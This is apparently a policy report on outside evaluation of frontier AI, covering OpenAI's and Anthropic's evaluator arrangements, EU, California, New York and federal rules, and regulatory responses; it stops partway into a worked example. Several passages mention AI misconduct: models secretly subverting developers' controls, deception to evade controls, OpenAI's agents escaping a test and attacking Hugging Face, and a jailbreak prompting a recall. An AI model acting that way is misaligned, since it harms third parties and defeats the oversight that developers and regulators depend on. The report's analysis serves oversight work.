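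### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms, which differ for each assessor.

| Assessor | Subject | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
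| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward); a further test of the monitoring system, agreed only provisionally | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
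| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with no further definition |

Goodfire's work is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI's interest also shows how close an evaluator and a developer can become. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but in the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it looks more like supplementation than confirmation.

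Apollo has published the most detail about its terms with OpenAI. It will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls and that models have not tried to subvert them during internal use. Two public reports will describe its methods and conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may withhold access because of technical difficulty, security or trade secrets, and may redact confidential evidence from the reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say publicly how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. METR and Redwood had no such right when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer.

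A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for part of a training run, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, perhaps in the system's logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If there is no proof and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

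The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken, and without it Apollo could publish a rumour as a finding. But staff interviews are most valuable when nobody wrote anything down, which is also when independent proof is hardest to find. A reader who learns that OpenAI refused to confirm something may not know whether it was trivial or alarming.

### How close is this to an employee's access?

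Many safety researchers thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

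Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. It pointed out that OpenAI acknowledged, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention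 Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and he saw the omission as a possible retreat. He also credited the company with choosing credible partners without being forced to.

The critics are right that OpenAI is not giving evaluators the same access as employees. METR's team at Anthropic comes much closer, although it too cannot see some things that many employees can. How much the difference matters depends on the question. To find out whether a training run rewarded deception, an evaluator needs versions of the model and records of the run, which OpenAI is providing. Access to Slack and chance conversations with staff would help more in finding problems that nobody has thought to ask about, and an evaluator limited to agreed claims and approved staff is much less likely to find those.

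### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the results of an investigation at Anthropic that shows how deep access can limit openness. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, received data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic treats this project as separate from its embedded evaluation programme, but both raise the difficulty of combining deep access with openness.

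METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Access helped METR both collect and weigh the evidence. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

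Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR conceded readers would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR's statements about redactions in the February pilot and the Hugging Face investigation had been far more reassuring.

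The redacted material includes an important part of the argument. METR said it saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also said its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation and that it was not confident in the conclusion. Outside experts would be most useful on a question like this, but they cannot see the evidence.

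Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, since a public explanation of how to train models faster could not be taken back. Withholding the explanation also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, as McCandlish acknowledged, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable.

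METR's report is fairly good evidence that working closely with a company does not stop evaluators from reaching uncomfortable conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down when METR announced that his company was speeding up. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would welcome faster progress. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A harder test would be a finding that Anthropic disputed and that could drive away customers.

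METR's list of publications does not yet include any report identified as coming from the six people working under Anthropic's October terms, and OpenAI's four assessors have only just begun. When their reports appear, readers will probably face the same problem of missing evidence. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator see the same confidential material and publish whether it agrees. The arrangements announced so far mostly give each evaluator its own subject. But at OpenAI, Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour that arose in training, so a disagreement between them would be informative. At Anthropic, SecureBio is reviewing the risk of chemical and biological weapons, which does not check METR's estimate of the speed-up. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, but that would not be an independent check.

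## What do laws and government agreements require?

Most of the outside testing described so far happened because a developer agreed to it. In December 2026, only the European Union's rules, of those compared here, let officials test a frontier model against the developer's wishes. California had a disclosure law in force, and New York's was about to take effect. Politicians in Sacramento and Washington had proposed much stronger rules, while the Trump administration relied on voluntary agreements.

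Several of these rules apply based on how many calculations a developer used to train its model. The usual American threshold is 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| Instrument and status | Trigger | Who evaluates | Evaluators' access | What becomes public | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) and its code of practice (voluntary) | More than 10^25 calculations, or a Commission decision | The developer, usually with outsiders under the code; the Commission if it chooses | "Sufficient" under the code; the Commission can demand access, including to source code | Summaries, where publishing them helps to reduce risk | The Commission can require fixes or a recall, and impose fines |
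| California's SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The developer | No requirement | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model | No ban; fines for breaking the disclosure rules or the developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | The developer | No requirement | Similar to SB 53 | Fines |
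| California's recommendations (proposed) | Major developers of advanced models | Licensed organisations, perhaps assigned by the state | Sufficient access at every stage | Not settled, but regulators would see unredacted findings | Shutdown order in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | More than 10^26; audit duties depend on revenue and spending | Auditors and licensed organisations that the developer hires | Unredacted records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report | Recommended fixes; suspension if catastrophe is imminent |
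| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signing it | An outside auditor, alongside the company's own controls | No enforceable right | No enforceable duty | No legal penalty |
| Federal reviews before release (voluntary) | The developer's agreement | The government | By agreement | The framework itself is unpublished | No duty to act |

Almost none of these triggers depends on a test result. Under the argument for evaluation, regulators would attach duties to models that tests show to be risky. These rules instead apply to developers based on computing power and money, and require evaluation afterwards, if at all. Officials can check both measures from records, without a dispute like the one over whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 270 hours. But such triggers miss dangerous models that are small, even as they cover harmless large ones.

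The EU allows exceptions to its threshold of 10^25 training calculations. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The threshold in California is ten times higher, so a model that took 4 × 10^25 calculations to train would face the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but fall below California's threshold.

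### In force: the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article does not mention outside evaluators. The expectation that developers use them comes from the code of practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act.

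Under the code, developers add an independent outside evaluation to their own. They can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

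A company that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls outside evaluators a key element of the Act's duty to assess and reduce risks. A developer that never used any might therefore have to explain why, even if it had not signed the code.

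The code's second exception makes the definition of "qualified" important. On 15 July 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators. Evaluators would need to understand the relevant danger, be skilled in testing for it, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and managerial independence. The Office published its response on 21 October and said its views might still change.

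A strict score would exclude evaluators that depend on developers, but it would also make it easier for developers to claim they had found nobody qualified. The Office could reduce this problem by publishing the names of evaluators that pass, since a developer could hardly claim to have found none while several on the list were available.

Under the code, a bad result does not by itself block a release. If an outside evaluator finds that a model gives attackers real help with hacking, the developer has to include the finding in its risk assessment, compare the risk with criteria it set earlier, and release the model only if the risk is acceptable. The developer describes this reasoning in a report to the AI Office, and has to publish a summary only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk.

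If the Commission disagrees, it can now demand documents and, if these are not enough to judge compliance, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

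Developers of open-weight models get only a partial exemption. If the licence is free and open, they do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. Commission guidelines from July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research or that restrict users above a certain size. Meta's Llama licences, which require very large companies to ask for separate permission, probably do not qualify.

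Under the guidelines, somebody who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This exempts small firms that adapt a model for their own work, but also nearly everyone who removes a model's safeguards, because that takes very little computing power.

### In force: California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations must publish a report when it releases a new one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

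California requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the National Law Review, loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can also count, as can harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

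Under these definitions, if a developer's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers without injuring anybody, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control. It might have to report the agents' deception, but only if the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. It is therefore debatable whether the law, which was meant to cover such events, required the developer to report the attack on Hugging Face.

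SB 53 also protects staff who disclose serious dangers, which a Governor of California (2025) announcement lists among the law's main benefits. But the protection covers only employees who work on critical safety risks, and only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or the appropriate people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so an employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a danger cannot count on SB 53 for protection and relies on the company's own rules about what staff may share.

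California's attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and can also sue on other grounds. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). If he wins, developers may become more careful about what they publish on safety, which could make their reports more accurate or just vaguer.

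### Enacted but not yet working

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), though developers had to start registering in November. Lawmakers amended the act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act creates a state office to oversee developers but does not require them to hire outside auditors.

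The table omits California's two other laws because they deal with evaluators rather than developers. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early draft, *AB 1405* (2025), shows that lawmakers had in mind audits that other state laws require.

SB 813 is California's version of Fathom's scheme for independent verification organisations. It became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first organisations, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). One earlier version of the bill would have created a commission with two sets of standards. Ordinary auditors would have checked whether a system met the law's minimum requirements, while verification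 organisations would have judged whether it went well beyond them. A California Assembly committee analysis called the verification organisations "effectively super-auditors".

The two laws create a supply of approved evaluators but do not require developers to use them. The governor's office marked mandatory outside oversight as new in its November recommendations. Until California adopts a similar requirement, developers can hire a certified organisation if they expect a favourable result, or not hire one at all.

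### What California's November recommendations would add

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up their work on both laws and asked a group of experts to suggest further rules. The order did not require a way to shut down models, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Four experts advised the state's Government Operations Agency, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

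The governor's office published the agency's 85-page report on 18 November. A press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), summarises it. The main change is that the state would set baseline safety standards. Each developer now writes its own framework, so an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework even if that framework is inadequate.

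Under California's proposal, licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and apply them throughout training, development and release. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. Officials could then see the kind of evidence that METR's readers could not see when Anthropic redacted most of it.

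The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or expertise. The experts also suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters. Assignment would remove part of that pressure, but a bill could leave it out and still claim to follow the report, which only asks the state to consider it.

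Another suggestion would add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors, and spend the money on CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This could help universities test models independently. But the surcharge would make auditing more expensive, even though the plan is meant to encourage it. A levy on revenue or computing power would raise money without adding to the price of audits.

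Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most incidents, and would still have 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face on 20 July. If the attack had been reportable, the 48-hour limit would have expired on 22 July and the 15-day limit on 4 August. A shorter limit gives officials more time to warn other possible victims. But first reports would often contain errors, just as OpenAI's first set of transcripts was incomplete, so developers would need to be able to correct them without penalty.

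The proposed power to order a shutdown attracted the most attention. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut down their own models. If there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, and the developer would not act, state officials could order it to stop the model. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift it once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident and update its safety guidance.

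A shutdown order would be much less effective against an open-weight model than against a closed one. The state could stop the developer from hosting the model and from releasing new versions, but it could not reach existing copies.

The report also proposes limits on using AI to develop more powerful AI. Developers would disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their own research, and the state could cap it. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on such risks and supports the plan, describes it as stronger than any previous government proposal. An evaluator checking compliance with the cap would need records of computing use rather than access to a finished model.

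The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, so they don't directly address discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health. The report argues that trained, credentialed auditors would later make those harms easier to assess too.

Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion on independent evaluation. Before joining Anthropic, he co-led the group that wrote the 2025 California Report.

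None of this was law in early December. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, had proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill to slow the pace of AI development. Newsom planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could prepare for future laws.

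Governor Newsom wanted a special session of the legislature but had little time left. The previous session ended on 30 November, and every bill that had not passed expired. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli expected lawmakers to take up AI in January. Becerra has promised to move quickly on independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority.

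An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. Lawmakers can make an urgent bill effective immediately with a two-thirds vote, and Wiblin points out that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. The start date of any new duties may therefore depend on whether nearly every Democrat agrees that AI is urgent.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925, the most detailed American bill on outside evaluation. The bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), puts developers in three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below.

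| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did |
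| Very large | Over three years, also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The revenue conditions create a loophole. A start-up that raised $12 billion from investors and spent it all on training, but had not yet sold anything, would be in the lowest tier no matter how powerful its model was. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, the law would cover fewer of those models each year unless Congress amended it.

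The annual auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, while the verification organisation continuously assesses whether that framework and the company's risk management are adequate. The bill defines "adequate" as enough protection to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

This standard is hard to apply. Suppose a model would probably bring $500 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model would meet the standard on a simple calculation, though many people would refuse such a gamble. The evaluator would also have to forecast economic benefits, which none of the organisations that now test frontier models specialises in. The developer would have a strong incentive to supply optimistic forecasts.

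The bill would give evaluators far more access than they get in current practice. They could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, as far as their work reasonably required. Developers could impose security rules, such as requiring evaluators to read sensitive papers only on the premises. The verification organisation would have to describe any significant limit on its access in its report.

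The process after a critical report would take about a month:

1. The organisation sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the organisation in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about each recommended fix.
3. Within another seven days, the organisation gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion. By the same deadline, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

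Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time makes it harder for the developer to negotiate changes first, though the bill does not forbid sharing drafts. Developers would have to justify redactions, and the Under Secretary could review any that seemed too broad.

The bill's text does not clearly require a developer to carry out the fixes. The developer must describe what it will do, and can face penalties of up to $1 million a day if it fails to respond or misrepresents its actions. Much of the bill's force depends on regulations that the Under Secretary has yet to write, which would set when a fix becomes compulsory.

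If the evaluators believed that a catastrophe was imminent, they would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the training, release or internal use of the model with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a final order lasting 90 days, which the Secretary could renew. Violations could carry penalties of $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could carry up to ten years in prison.

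Courts would have less power under the federal bill than under California's plan, which would let a developer ask a judge to suspend an order immediately. Under the federal bill, no court could block a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The developer would first have to apply to the Secretary for a hearing, with a decision due within 30 days. This would protect the public if the danger is real, but a mistaken order could keep a safe model off the market for weeks.

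Under the bill, nobody could sue a licensed organisation over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the organisation's wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. Carelessness alone would not expose it to such lawsuits, though it could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. The developer would choose which licensed organisation to hire. For the annual audits, neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result.

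The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a licensed organisation. If Congress had passed the bill in January 2027 and the department had used all 180 days, the first assessment might not have started until mid-2028. If no qualified organisation applied for a licence, the developers' duty to hire one would never begin.

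Section 9 of the bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reporting for frontier AI. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. It is unclear whether the word "new" would exempt laws already in force, such as SB 53. California's proposals on evaluators and 48-hour reports would probably be blocked, since they add the kinds of duty that the bill reserves for the federal government.

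The bill was unlikely to pass in its original form. Any bill still pending will die when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Wiblin, who wants state AI laws to survive, reported that overriding them was practically off the agenda until then. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be a top priority for the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). President Trump could still veto any bills the new Congress passes.

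### Voluntary agreements in Washington

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement. Trump called the accord morally binding, but unlike a law, it cannot be enforced in court.

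The Accord and the FRONTIER Act both involve an outside auditor that the company hires. Under the bill, an auditor who could not see the records could say so in a report that officials would read, and the government could fine the company. Under the Accord, that auditor could resign or complain, and the company could choose another. The Accord could still have some effect, because a company that breaks a public promise to the president risks his anger and its customers' trust.

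The government also reviews some models before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that included voluntary security cooperation between government and companies, according to Rise8's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for GovTech*. Tucker (2026) reported in August that many details of the resulting process remained confidential, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. The framework for the voluntary 30-day reviews is still unpublished.

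A government can justify secrecy much more easily for the contents of a hacking test than for the rules of a review, such as which models it examines and what it does if it finds a danger. The European Commission may never use its powers to recall a model, but developers and the public can read the conditions for using them.

WilmerHale expects committees in the new Congress to ask what evaluations the federal testing centre, CAISI, now carries out, and whether changes in its leadership and staff have affected its independence. The centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress can demand documents without passing a law, so it could obtain the framework well before any bill on evaluation takes effect.

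## How can a regulator act on the results without blocking useful models?

A regulator with a test result can do anything from publishing it to taking the model off the market. Heavier measures stop more of the dangerous models but do more damage when the result is wrong. A false alarm, in which a safe model fails, can deprive people of a useful product, while a false pass, in which a dangerous model passes, misleads everyone who relies on the result.

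### Publishing results and checking claims

The lightest option is to publish the results and let others decide how to respond. Customers, insurers and investors gain information, and developers with good results gain a selling point. Publishing costs little beyond the evaluation itself. A false alarm does limited damage, because nobody has to act on it and the developer can reply. To give published audits more force, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

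Publishing an evaluation result does little when the people who read it are not the ones at risk. A company choosing a coding assistant, for example, has no strong reason to reject one because it would also help criminals break into someone else's network.

An auditor can also check whether a developer has kept its own safety promises. This suits a regulator with few specialists, because the auditor does the technical work. The Illinois legislature passed a bill of this kind, SB 315, in 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), SB 315 would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year. The auditor would report whether the company had substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations and assess its internal controls. State officials could read the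 report, and the public would get a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it.

These audits cost money every year whether or not the developer's models are dangerous. They also make it risky for developers to promise a lot, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. Governor Newsom's September order therefore asked for proposals for verifying frameworks against standards that an independent verification organisation considers adequate, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Under Anthropic's June proposal, which also goes beyond compliance, evaluators would publish a review of each developer's risk report and state whether they disagreed with its estimate of any major risk.

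### Duties that grow with measured risk

Under a graduated system, the result determines what the developer must do. If a model gives hackers no real help, the developer might only have to publish a report. If it helps beginners hack, the developer might also have to monitor users. If it can attack a defended network by itself, the developer might have to protect the weights strictly and get a new outside test before each major update. Developers of harmless models benefit most because they avoid the heavier duties.

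Developers benefit if their models score just below a threshold, as many of the pollution readings in Gujarat did. Adding duties in many small steps works better than adding them in one large step, because a developer has less reason to cheat if crossing a threshold adds one modest duty, and a false alarm does less harm. But more thresholds mean more disputes. METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen on different sides of any threshold between 12 and 270 hours.

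### Protection from lawsuits

A state can also reward developers whose models pass an approved evaluation by protecting them from some lawsuits, an arrangement called a liability safe harbour. Developers gain certainty, evaluators gain customers, and the state gets companies to volunteer for testing. But people harmed by a model that should not have passed may be unable to sue the developer.

Under an early version of SB 813, a bill California considered in 2025, private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

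*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, explains that this would also protect companies that used a certified model. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in its self-driving vehicles but puts them on the road anyway. If one of the vehicles killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or from the developer of the driving software.

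Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that independent experts could keep standards up to date as the technology changed. Among the opponents, the Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' association, pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care". In *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, Reason Foundation warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance.

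The committee's most persuasive objection was that a company with a certificate has little reason to look for new dangers, and some reason to avoid finding them, since knowing about a danger could make later harm look intentional. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards.

Lawmakers weakened the protection in stages. Suppose a certified chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, and the victim's family sues the developer for negligence:

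- *March 2025 draft.* The developer shows its certificate and wins, unless the family can prove intentional misconduct.
- *April 2025 amendments.* The court presumes that the developer took due care, but the family can overcome this with contrary evidence. Since people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, the presumption would probably have made little difference.
- *Law enacted in September 2026.* According to the text carried by CalMatters, the fact that an auditor followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court weighs it with everything else.

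The enacted law also provides that failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a company liable. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) concludes that an audit can still help reduce liability. An audit could also hurt a developer that ignored its auditor's warnings. This design seems better than the first draft's, because a court looks at harm that has already happened, which an evaluator would have to predict.

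### Approval before release

Under an approval system, a developer cannot release a model until a regulator allows it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called for this in June, comparing AI to cars, aircraft and drugs. In his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed to meet high safety standards, the government would have its release "blocked or reversed".

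Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators might eventually approve large training runs in advance, as they do with some biological experiments and rocket launches. This would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which a check before release would miss.

Requiring approval before release benefits the public most when harm would be irreversible, so it is easiest to justify for powerful open-weight models. But it also delays safe models. Regulators may become too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a model that causes a disaster but seldom notices the benefits lost when they delay a useful one. Large developers can afford the approval process more easily than small ones, so Amodei's company might gain an advantage from rules like those he proposes.

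In Belfield's version of approval, a regulator that is not satisfied can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of rejecting the model.

### Orders to fix or withdraw a model

A regulator can let developers release models freely and act when something goes wrong. Safe models then reach users without delay, and the regulator learns from real use. But by the time it acts, the model may already have harmed people, and customers may depend on it. If the weights are open, a withdrawal order also can't remove the copies people have downloaded.

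Without a clear process, a regulator's response to a suspected flaw can block useful models, as happened in the US in 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic said the government believed it knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company disputed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and said other available models carried the same risks.

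Allied governments lost access too, although many had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their critical systems. Outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified, because the government had no public rule about how serious a flaw must be to warrant an order or what a developer must do to get it lifted.

In most cases like this, ordering the developer to fix the problem would be a more sensible first step than ordering it to withdraw the model. The developer of a closed model can often add a filter within days, and customers may hardly notice. Withdrawal makes more sense when the fix fails or the danger is immediate. Either way, the developer needs to see the evidence against its model and have a quick way to contest it.

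### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers to estimate how many useful models a testing rule would block. Of 10,000 new models, 2%, or 200, are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes society a loss of 50 units, and holding back any model, safe or dangerous, causes a loss of 1 unit.

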